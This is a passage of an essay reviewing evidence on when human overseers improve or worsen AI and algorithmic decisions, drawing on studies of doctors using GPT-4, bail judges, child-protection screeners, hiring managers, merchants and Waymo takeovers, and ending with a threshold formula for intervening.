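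The same researchers ran two of the pooled experiments, with the same kind of participants and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time in both. In the first, participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone scored 55 percent and people with the AI's advice scored 69, so wrong corrections outnumbered successful ones by four per 100 reviews. In the second, participants classified pictures of birds. People alone scored 81 percent and people with advice scored 90, so successful corrections outnumbered wrong ones by 17 per 100 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer.

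In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Failing to catch the AI's errors can't lower a person's score below the AI's own, so wherever the AI gave a complete answer and the person still scored lower, the person must have departed from AI answers that were better than their own. The pooled figures don't show whether people considered those answers and rejected them or paid them little attention.

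The experiments didn't assign people at random to be better or worse than the AI, so something else about the tasks may explain part of the pattern. Most participants also had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same literature, found that most studies overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling them how their decisions turned out. The studies that gave this feedback showed tentatively better results. A doctor who has worked with one system for years might know its weaknesses far better than a volunteer who first used it an hour ago.

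Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and pool experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 effects came from experiments that had tested the AI alone, so the second figure is based on much less evidence. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. A doctor who interviews and examines the patient while an AI interprets the results has fewer chances to overrule it than a doctor who repeats its work.

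The evidence from medicine alone is milder. The essay cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which concluded that teams of clinicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. The review did not conclude that the teams did worse, so it gives less support to the idea that a doctor's corrections do harm. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which summarises the review, adds that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, and that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other.

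Some of the best results in medical AI come from doctors working with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard two radiologists. With AI support, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do. But the trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists' overrides added to the gain or reduced it.

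### Rejecting good advice, or never getting it

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) made many people doubt doctors' use of AI. In late 2023, 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use ChatGPT with GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the other half had only the references. Graders who did not know who had written each answer scored the doctors' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76 percent with the chatbot and 74 percent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

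The trial does not show that the doctors lost 16 points by overruling GPT-4. They wrote their own questions to the chatbot, while the researchers gave GPT-4 the full case with a carefully developed prompt. Sixteen of the 25 doctors in the chatbot group had never used such a tool, had used one only once, or used one less than once a month. Many may never have seen an answer worth 92 percent, in which case they had no such answer to override. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure why good advice went unused.

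A later trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, removed much of this uncertainty. Seventy doctors worked on the same six cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to collaborate. The doctors pasted in the full text of each case. The model gave its own analysis, compared it with the doctor's and commented on the differences. One group of doctors saw the AI's analysis first. The other wrote down their own answers first and could then revise them.

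| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with their usual references | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups clearly beat unassisted doctors, and neither differed significantly from the AI. The underlying model was no better than in the earlier trial, which suggests that much of the 16-point gap came from how doctors had used the chatbot. But the trial was too small to show whether doctors' corrections do harm. The researchers designed it to detect ten-point differences between the two groups and graded only 30 answers from the AI alone, so it could easily have missed a real loss of two or five points.

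In this case the doctors saw the AI's advice, so their revisions provide some evidence about overrides. Among doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Only 61 of the initial answers had earned full marks, so at least 22 of the unchanged answers had room to improve. Some of those doctors may have rejected good advice, but in other cases the AI may have had nothing better to offer. In the 12 cases where scores fell, doctors made the opposite mistake and gave up a better answer after consulting the AI.

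The trial also suggests that an AI's good advice can be lost before a doctor has a chance to reject it. When doctors answered first, the AI saw their answers, and its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 percent of sampled cases, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. The AI may sometimes have repeated a doctor's mistake that it would otherwise have challenged. A count of overrides would miss these cases because the doctor and the AI appeared to agree.

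A chatbot without any special design can help doctors decide what to do next. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 physicians worked through five patient-management cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler put more weight on a study of real patients. Zeltzer and colleagues (2025) examined 461 online urgent-care visits in which an AI questioned the patient by chat and recommended tests and treatment. A doctor who could read those recommendations then spoke with the patient and decided what to do. Expert reviewers rated the AI's recommendations better in about 21 percent of visits and the doctor's better in 11 percent, and they rated the two equal in the rest. If every difference was an override, wrong corrections outnumbered useful ones by nearly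 two to one.

Zeltzer and colleagues did not know whether the doctors had looked at the AI's recommendations, so some of the apparent overrides may just be what the doctors would have done anyway. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* adds that the visits were for simple complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary, and that in 21 percent of cases the AI was not confident enough to recommend anything. The reviewers also knew which recommendations came from the AI. Of these studies, this one still comes closest to a direct count of wrong corrections on real patients, and its results support the essay's argument. They also show that a clinic would still have needed doctors to treat the patients for whom the AI made no recommendation.

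### When doctors override medication alerts

Doctors have been overruling software for decades. When they order a drug, the prescribing system may warn that the patient is allergic to it, that the dose is too high for the patient's kidneys, or that the drug interacts badly with another. These alerts usually follow fixed rules and are much cruder than a modern AI, but they are useful for research because reviewers can use the patient's record to judge whether each override made sense.

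*Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) covers 157,483 alerts over three years. Doctors overrode 53 percent of them, and reviewers judged that 53 percent of a sample of those overrides were also appropriate. The share varied with the kind of alert, from 92 percent for allergy warnings to only 12 percent for warnings about kidney function. An allergy warning may concern a drug that the patient has taken for years without trouble, which the doctor can learn by asking. Doctors can't see failing kidneys by looking at a patient, but the software has the laboratory result.

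Wong and colleagues followed up on what happened to patients in *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit* (2018). They examined 2,448 overridden alerts and judged 81.6 percent of the overrides appropriate. They then counted adverse drug events, including potential ones that could have injured the patient but did not. There were 2.74 per 100 appropriate overrides and 16.5 per 100 inappropriate ones. Those rates imply roughly these totals:

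| | Overrides | Adverse drug events, actual or potential |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 1,998 | 55 |
| Inappropriate (wrong corrections) | 450 | 74 |

Fewer than a fifth of the overrides were wrong, but more than half of the events followed those wrong overrides. Forbidding overrides would have prevented some of those 74 events, but it would also have forced doctors to change about 2,000 orders they had good reason to keep, including drugs that critically ill patients needed. The comparison between kidney and allergy warnings suggests that it would be better to make some alerts harder to override than others.

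High override rates are poor evidence that doctors distrust machines too much, because the machine may often be wrong. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning system, already in use in hospitals, that independent researchers tested on new patients. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it assigned the higher risk to the patient with sepsis about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A doctor would be sensible to overrule that system often, but overruling an AI that is right nine times in ten just as often would do great damage.

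### Accepting wrong advice

Hospitals can't prevent mistakes just by telling doctors to defer to AI, because doctors also accept bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a test of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All could consult a chatbot's recommendations on six written cases, but for one group, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. That group scored 14 percentage points lower than the group given sound advice.

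Half the advice was bad, which is far more than a doctor should meet in practice. If the whole loss came from the three cases with bad advice, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower on average. With an AI that gave such bad advice in one case in ten, the average loss would be about three points. That is much less than the 16 points by which GPT-4 alone outscored doctors who had access to it in the trial by Goh and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the trials had different participants and points on a test don't measure harm. One accepted error that kills a patient may outweigh many rejected improvements that would each have spared a patient a week of discomfort. The trial with the bad advice also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how the misled doctors would have done on their own.

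In Vinas, Blanco and Matute's *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), physicians gave an invented drug to a series of invented patients. An AI had labelled each patient as highly or barely sensitive to it. The labels were wrong. The drug worked equally well in both groups, and the physicians could have learned this from the results they saw, but they generally went on trusting the labels. In a second experiment, the drug didn't work for anyone, and the physicians failed to notice that too.

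Doctors reject good advice in some studies and accept bad advice in others, and one likely reason is whether they already had an opinion. Nobody has a prior view about an invented drug, but a doctor who has just diagnosed a patient has an answer to defend. The trial by Everett and colleagues fits this explanation. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis before forming their own view scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first. The researchers suspect that advice is more persuasive when it comes first. Seeing it first helped because the AI was usually right. With a worse AI, it would probably make doctors accept more errors, so a hospital that shows the AI's analysis first to reduce wrong corrections should expect doctors to miss more of the AI's mistakes.

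Relying on AI may also weaken the skill doctors need to correct it well. Sánchez reports that after doctors began routinely using AI in colonoscopies, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 22.4 percent of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4 percent. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. The *JAMA* article cites such loss of skill, along with doctors' distrust of algorithms, as reasons why human oversight will get worse.

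### What the law rewards

A doctor deciding whether to follow an AI has to think about lawsuits as well as the patient. In American law, a patient who sues for malpractice must generally show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, roughly what a competent doctor would have done, and that this caused harm. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) quotes Richard Anderson, who chairs the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, as saying that if a doctor follows unusual AI advice and the patient does badly, the doctor has by definition violated the standard of care. If the patient does well, he said, there is no lawsuit, but the doctor gets no legal credit for the success.

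Suppose the usual treatment works for 80 patients in 100 and the AI recommends an unfamiliar one that works for 90. A doctor who follows the AI will have 10 failures, and in each the patient's lawyer can point to a departure from normal practice. A doctor who always overrides it will have 20 failures, all after treatment that most colleagues would defend. On Anderson's account, the second doctor is safer in court, so the law encourages doctors to reject sound but unfamiliar recommendations even when they suspect the AI is right.

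Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the incentive may be weaker than this. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a study in which 2,000 American adults judged a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. Each participant read one of four versions, in which an AI had recommended either standard or nonstandard care and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Accepting a recommendation of standard care protected the doctor, but rejecting a recommendation of nonstandard care and giving standard care instead brought no similar protection. The participants seem to have considered both the AI's recommendation and what doctors normally do.

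Overruling an AI can increase a doctor's legal risk. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked participants to judge a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56 percent sided with the patient, compared with 73 percent when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. For a missed lung cancer, the figures were 65 and 79 percent. An AI's warning leaves a record that the patient's lawyer can show to a jury. The participants judged only cases in which the AI had been right, but the legal risk gives radiologists a reason to act on every flag, including false ones.

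These experiments can't show what happens in real disputes. Mock jurors read a short description and hear no expert witnesses, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. Doctors may also act on what their insurers and colleagues tell them about the law, regardless of how jurors would decide. In an AMA survey that Littrell cites, doctors named clear rules on liability among their top priorities for regulating AI.

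The pressure could eventually reverse. At a health summit in September 2026, an OpenAI executive said that failing to get a second opinion from AI was already malpractice. The company would profit if courts agreed, and six physicians' organisations objected the next day to claims that doctors can't be trusted to decide without consulting AI. But Anderson also expects AI to become the standard of care in time, sooner in some places than others. Once it does, a doctor who overrides the AI will be departing from normal practice, and accepting its advice will be the safest legal choice even when the doctor has good reason to think the advice is wrong.

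## What do overrides cost in courts, companies and vehicles?

Medical studies often can't show whether a doctor rejected an AI's advice or never looked at it. Bail decisions in one large mid-Atlantic US city leave less doubt, because before each decision the judge read a report that included an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain the defendant. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether judges improved on the algorithm when they overrode it, using 37,855 of these cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020.

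### How the bail study works

The algorithm added up points for things such as the defendant's age, past convictions and pending charges, and gave one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date and another for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detaining anyone with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16 percent of defendants. Release rates fell by almost 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention, so the judges evidently paid attention to it. But they could overrule it, and did so in 12 percent of the cases where it recommended release and 54 percent of those where it recommended detention.

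Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they compared the results with those of releasing the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores. Simply counting misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, would be unfair to lenient judges, who may knowingly accept more risk in order to jail fewer people. At equal release rates, any difference in misconduct would come from how well the judge and the algorithm ranked defendants by risk.

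Nobody knows how the people whom the judges detained would have behaved if released, which is called the selective labels problem. The study gets around this in four steps.

1. Take all defendants with risk scores below some cutoff. Judges worked rotating shifts and received cases almost at random within them, so each judge saw a similar mix of these defendants.
2. For each judge, work out what share of the group the judge released, and what share of those released went on to miss court or be arrested.
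3. Plot the judges on a graph, draw a line through them, and extend it to the point where a judge would release the whole group. The line's height at that point is an estimate of the misconduct rate if the algorithm released everyone below the cutoff. Some judges released nearly everyone in the low-risk groups, so the line often needs little extending.
4. Repeat this for other cutoffs to get an estimate for each release rate, and compare every judge's actual misconduct rate with the algorithm's estimated one.

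The misconduct rate among the people the judges released was, on average, 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. For a judge who released 800 people, that means about 19 more who missed court or were arrested again. After allowing for chance, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better.

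They also estimate that 69 percent of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. This figure is much less certain, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 percent to nearly all. A judge can do worse than chance by consistently detaining the wrong people. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9 percent committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if everyone had been released. If that estimate is right, the people in jail were on average less likely to commit misconduct than the people the judges let out. Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total, because more people would have been free to commit it.

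The judges may have had goals other than preventing misconduct, though the law in this city allowed them to consider only that risk. The results were similar when the study counted only violent arrests or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Because the study compares judges at equal release rates, general leniency doesn't count against them. But if a judge releases a single mother instead of a slightly safer man with no children, to spare her family, the study counts that as poor judgement, as the law there would.

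The method also depends on extending the line correctly. In a more cautious version, Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and considered the best and worst cases for the remaining defendants. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. A more sophisticated algorithm would have beaten about 95 percent of them.

### What the better judges did differently

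Ten percent of 62 is about six judges, and the data were too noisy to identify them reliably. To find out what made some judges better, Angelova and colleagues compared those whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent with the rest. The better group probably includes a few judges who did no better than the algorithm. Even so, misconduct was 1.5 percentage points lower than under the algorithm among the people this group released, and 3.5 points higher among those the other group released.

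The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and at similar risk scores. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group. Nothing else about the judges' backgrounds clearly predicted their performance, including years of experience, political party and whether they had a law degree.

The two groups also used the information in the algorithm's score in much the same way, but they differed in how they used everything else. The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or had an out-of-state address, although neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They were more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct. They also set cash bail more often, while the better judges more often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol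 problems.

The weaker judges also reacted strongly to shocking cases. After they heard a case in which a defendant out on bail had been arrested for murder, rape or another serious violent crime, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, although such a case has almost no bearing on the next defendant. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the largest drop, roughly 12 points, two shifts after the case. The better judges' release rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the extra detentions were mainly of people the algorithm had rated low-risk, and they brought no detectable drop in the misconduct rate.

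In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones said they gave less weight to race and more to mental health, addiction and what the defendant could afford to pay. Angelova and colleagues suggest training other judges to do the same. That might help, but the survey covers only what good judges say they consider. A judge who can't tell which defendants with addictions will turn up in court may not learn to do so by being told to think about addiction.

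A city that wanted fewer missed court dates and arrests could take away judges' power to override, but it would lose the contribution of the best judges. Letting only the good judges override would work better still, if the city could identify them. Skill seems to last, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. But more than three years of records, averaging about 600 cases per judge, were not enough to grade individual judges with confidence, and most organisations have far less data on their overseers.

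### When the score itself was wrong

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, an algorithm has helped them by scoring each case from 1 to 20. When the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the system labels the case a "mandatory screen-in," and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

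Some time after the launch, the county discovered that some database searches were returning zeros instead of information about the family, so screeners were seeing scores based on bad data. The fault created an experiment that no one could ethically have set up with real children. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from the correct data and checked what the screeners had done.

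Screeners overrode the mandatory label, choosing not to investigate, in 34 percent of all the cases that had it and 43 percent of those that should not have had it. They did even better when a score was too low. Among cases showing a score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30 percent of the rest. The results supported their choices. Investigators opened a case for services in more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

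The screeners may not have realised that anything was wrong with the scores. They had heard the phone call and could look up the family's records in a separate system, where the information was correct. A low-risk family will usually sound less worrying on the phone, whatever its score. So the study shows that an overseer with an independent source of information can make up for a broken input, sometimes without noticing that it is broken. It doesn't show that the screeners could predict better than a working algorithm, which most of the bail judges failed to do.

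The number of wrong corrections is also unknown. Screeners declined to investigate about a third of the families with the mandatory label, so there is no record of what a visit would have found. When the label was a mistake, screeners still followed it more often than not.

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a working risk score in a randomized trial with 4,681 reports to a child protection agency. The teams deciding whom to investigate could consult the score for a randomly chosen group of families. The teams investigated about as many families as before, but hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children in the group with scores.

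The teams achieved this without investigating more of the children with high scores. The score predicted whether a child would end up in foster care, while the teams also seem to have considered whether a visit would help. If an agency already knows a high-risk family well, another investigation may add little. Passing over that family for one whose situation has just changed overrides the score's ranking, but it could easily serve the agency's goals better. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with scores did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They relied on statistical modelling because letting the algorithm decide by itself was legally and practically impossible.

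A second trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors could see a risk score, children at the highest predicted risk received more services and foster placements, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. Both trials randomly varied whether people saw the score, but not whether they could overrule it, so they are good evidence for giving people an algorithm's advice and weaker evidence for giving them the final decision.

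Overrides might do harm in the bail court and good in child protection because the child protection teams had more information the algorithm lacked, and a score less relevant to their decision. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before speaking to anyone, and the hearing lasted less than five minutes. The algorithm's score already reflected much of what they knew, and it predicted the outcome the law told them to prevent. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, teams of about five people discussed a new allegation that was not in the algorithm's data, and the score predicted something only loosely related to their decision. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation, but the same pattern appears in business.

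### Managers who overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examines a common claim among managers that they can tell things about a job applicant that no test can measure. It covers 15 firms that hired people for simple service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red according to how well people with similar answers had done in the job. Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone they liked.

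High staff turnover was expensive for these firms. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, and new hires spent their first several weeks in paid training. The study's main measure of a good hire was therefore how long the worker stayed, and the test helped predict this. Among workers who left, greens stayed 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds. New hires also stayed longer after firms introduced the test.

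Hoffman and colleagues counted an "exception" whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. Managers who make many exceptions should end up with better workers if they make them only when they have information the test doesn't capture, for instance that a yellow applicant did the same job well elsewhere. They should end up with worse workers if the exceptions come from bias or misplaced confidence.

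Across 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, managers who made more exceptions hired people who quit or lost their jobs sooner, even when choosing from similar groups of applicants. The firms also recorded output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and there was no sign that exceptions raised it, so the managers don't seem to have been giving up loyalty for speed.

This evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomized trial. Nobody assigned managers to make more or fewer exceptions, and those who made many may have worked in places where people quit more for other reasons. The data also don't include job offers. If every green applicant turned down the job and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire would look like an exception even though the manager had followed the test. Hoffman and colleagues checked for both problems as far as their data allowed, and the pattern remained.

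Some of the exceptions may still have been good decisions. A manager who makes two a year may have excellent reasons for both, while one who makes fifty is probably relying on a hunch for most of them. A firm could limit the number of exceptions so that managers save them for the applicants they feel surest about. This would work only if managers are more often right when they feel surer, which the study did not test.

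### Merchants who overrule a stocking tool

A chain of car parts stores used software to flag slow-selling products so that stores could clear them from the shelves. Its merchants, the employees who choose the stock, rejected more than half of the recommendations and kept the products. To test these overrides, the company followed the merchants in some stores and the software in others chosen at random. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report the results in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*.

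In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, merchants' overrides of the software reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). Overrides raised profitability by more than 23 percent for products that were new to the market. The overall effect was negative because most of the products were established or in decline, and the software did better on those.

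The software forecast demand largely from past sales, and a new part has none. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts from a dealer, so the chain's records show little demand even for a part that breaks often. The manufacturer knows how many the dealers are ordering, and merchants told the researchers in interviews that they talk to manufacturers all the time. A merchant who kept a new part on the shelf may therefore have had a good reason that was missing from the software's data. Merchants had much less to add about a ten-year-old part with a long sales record.

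Here the product was unfamiliar to the machine, and the humans knew about it from other sources. In AlphaGo's match, by contrast, move 37 was unfamiliar to the human experts, so their sense that it was wrong was little evidence that it was. An overseer deciding whether to step in could usefully ask whether the human or the machine has less experience of the case at hand.

The merchants did much better in a later experiment. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports on a chain of spare parts stores that let merchants change the sales forecast before an algorithm used it to decide how much to stock. Profitability was 4.92 percent higher than when the algorithm worked without them. The merchants could change only the forecast, whereas in the earlier experiment they vetoed the algorithm's final decision.

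The two experiments did not directly test whether people should correct an algorithm's inputs but never its outputs, and they covered different products and decisions. New products can't explain the whole improvement, since they made up only 521 of the 17,476 products and the improvement also appeared among established products with high profit margins.

The benefit was also very uneven. In *Web Appendix to "Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs"*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele ranked the products by their total profit in the previous year. The top fifth accounted for about 97 percent of the net gain from the merchants' changes. In three of the lower-ranked tenths, the changes reduced profits. Yet the merchants changed the forecasts for about four in five products, regardless of rank. The company could probably have kept nearly all of the benefit, and saved much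 of its merchants' time, by asking them to review only the top fifth.

The same appendix explains why an overseer with real knowledge can still do harm. Let *e* be the error in the algorithm's forecast and *h* the change the merchant makes to it. The spread of the errors that remain, measured by their variance, is

var(*e* + *h*) = var(*e*) + var(*h*) + 2 cov(*e*, *h*).

The merchants' changes add variance, var(*h*). They also remove some error if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low, which makes the covariance, cov(*e*, *h*), negative. The variance of the forecast errors falls only if cov(*e*, *h*) is below −½ var(*h*). For these merchants, var(*h*) was about 2,361 and cov(*e*, *h*) was about −2,065, so their changes reduced the variance by 2 × 2,065 − 2,361, or about 1,770.

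Suppose a forecast is 10 units too high. A merchant who lowers it by 5 halves the error. One who lowers it by 25 also moves it in the right direction but leaves it 15 too low, a larger error than the original. The overseer therefore has to know roughly how wrong the algorithm is, not just that it is wrong.

### Replaying a driver's takeover

After a safety driver takes over a self-driving car, engineers can use the car's recordings to simulate what it would have done. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, does this.

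The engineers give the driving software the sensor recordings and the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, then let it carry on driving in simulation. They count a contact only if the simulated car ever occupies the same space as another vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian did in the recording.

If the simulated car overlaps a recorded vehicle, that doesn't prove they would have crashed, because other people would have reacted to what the car did. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that begins to slow down for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross. The safety driver takes over and keeps up the speed, so the vehicle behind has no reason to brake. If the engineers replay the scene with the self-driving car slowing down, the recorded vehicle behind drives through it. To avoid such false crashes, they replace the recorded vehicle with one controlled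 by a simulated human driver that brakes or swerves after a realistic reaction delay.

Google used an early version of this method in a 2015 report on 69 occasions when test drivers had taken over for safety reasons. In simulation, 13 of them would have ended in contact without the takeover. Google said that some of the other 56 had exposed real faults in the car's driving, so they were not all needless. For example, a driver is right to stop a car from running a red light even if the junction is empty.

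Waymo's later takeover figures can't be compared directly with Google's, because Waymo counted every time a driver switched off the automated mode for any reason. Only a tiny fraction of these takeovers had to do with safety, while Google's 69 were all safety takeovers. In 2019 Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, with a trained driver at the wheel. In replay, the car would have made contact in 29 cases if the driver had not taken over. That is less than 0.1 percent of Waymo's takeovers, compared with about 19 percent of Google's. We can't tell from this difference whether drivers became more cautious or the cars became better.

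Even for a single takeover, replay can't fully settle whether the driver was right. For simplicity, the published results use a model that assumes people always react the same way in the same situation. Suppose an attentive driver behind would brake in time, but one in five drivers would be looking at a phone and hit the car. A replay with an attentive driver shows no contact, but the safety driver who took over prevented a 20 percent chance of a crash and only slightly disrupted the test. Most people would call that a good decision. Schwall and colleagues note that engineers can instead simulate a range of reactions and estimate the probability of a crash, which is closer to what the safety driver needed to know.

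None of the 29 simulated contacts looked likely to cause severe or life-threatening injuries, and nearly all of the 47 contacts in the study, real and simulated, involved a mistake by another road user. Still, preventing 29 collisions justifies a great many unnecessary takeovers if each one interrupts automated driving only for a moment. The trade-off would be worse if takeovers themselves caused accidents, or if the company trained its software to imitate them.

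### A wrong answer in Austin

Waymo's driverless cars have nobody at the wheel to take over, but they can ask a remote worker for help. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a case in which that help made things worse.

Shortly before 8 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for the bus on a road like this one. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop.

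The car then sent Waymo's remote assistance service the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered no. The car drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four before the Waymo car moved off and one just behind it. Nobody was hurt.

The software sent the agent a question, received a wrong answer and acted on it. The agent didn't spontaneously take control, as a safety driver might, or overrule a car that was confident it should wait. But the effect was the same as a wrong correction, because human input replaced a lawful stop with an illegal pass. A company that counted only the times its staff took control would miss this case.

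The board hasn't yet determined the probable cause or explained why the agent said no. The incident doesn't show that the car would have been safer without human help. Austin's school district had reported several other incidents of Waymo cars passing stopped buses since the start of the school year, and in December 2025 the company had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. That record was a good reason to have the car check with somebody. But one person's answer, which can be wrong, shouldn't be enough to send a car past children boarding a bus. The car was empty, so waiting a little longer would have done almost no harm. A safer design could require a second confirmation before driving on but none before staying stopped.

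## When should an overseer step in?

The Waymo car in Austin was empty, so waiting would have done little harm, and even a small chance of children boarding would have justified it. An overseer needs much stronger evidence before stepping in when a wrong correction would do a lot of harm and the AI's mistake would do little.

### The rule for one decision

Let *p* be the probability that the AI's action is bad, meaning worse than what the overseer would put in its place. Let *H* be the harm that a right correction prevents, and *L* the loss from a wrong one. Stepping in saves *H* with probability *p* and loses *L* with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it pays when

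*pH* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L*/(*L* + *H*).

The right-hand side is the best intervention threshold. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the overseer should step in when the action is more likely to be bad than good. The threshold falls to 10 percent if *H* is nine times *L* and rises to 90 percent if *L* is nine times *H*. In the earlier example, where 11 percent of unfamiliar actions were bad, vetoing every unfamiliar action is worthwhile only if a bad action does more than about eight times as much harm as a needless veto.

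*H* also depends on how good the replacement is. It is close to zero when the overseer may be unable to find a better move, as at AlphaGo's move 79.

Doctors face the same problem when deciding whether to treat a disease that the patient may not have. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the threshold for treatment in 1975, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit is what treatment does for a sick patient and the harm is what it does to a healthy one. Replacing the benefit with *H* and the harm with *L* gives the overseer's formula.

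The formula has proved hard to apply in medicine. Djulbegovic and colleagues write that doctors have not used it widely, because its thresholds looked implausibly far from the ones they act on. One difficulty is that patients value outcomes differently. Drugs that prevent blood clots can cause bleeding, and in one version of the formula the threshold for treatment doubles for a patient who minds the bleeding twice as much. An overseer who steps in on someone else's behalf has to know what that person cares about, as well as how likely the AI is to be wrong.

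Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same harm twice, which an overseer could easily do. If "bad" means that an action lacks permission, *H* should be the average harm from such actions, most of which may do no damage. If "bad" means that the action will destroy data, *H* should be the full harm from losing the data, but *p* is then much smaller. An overseer who combines the larger probability with the larger harm will step in far too often.

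### What is a standing veto worth?

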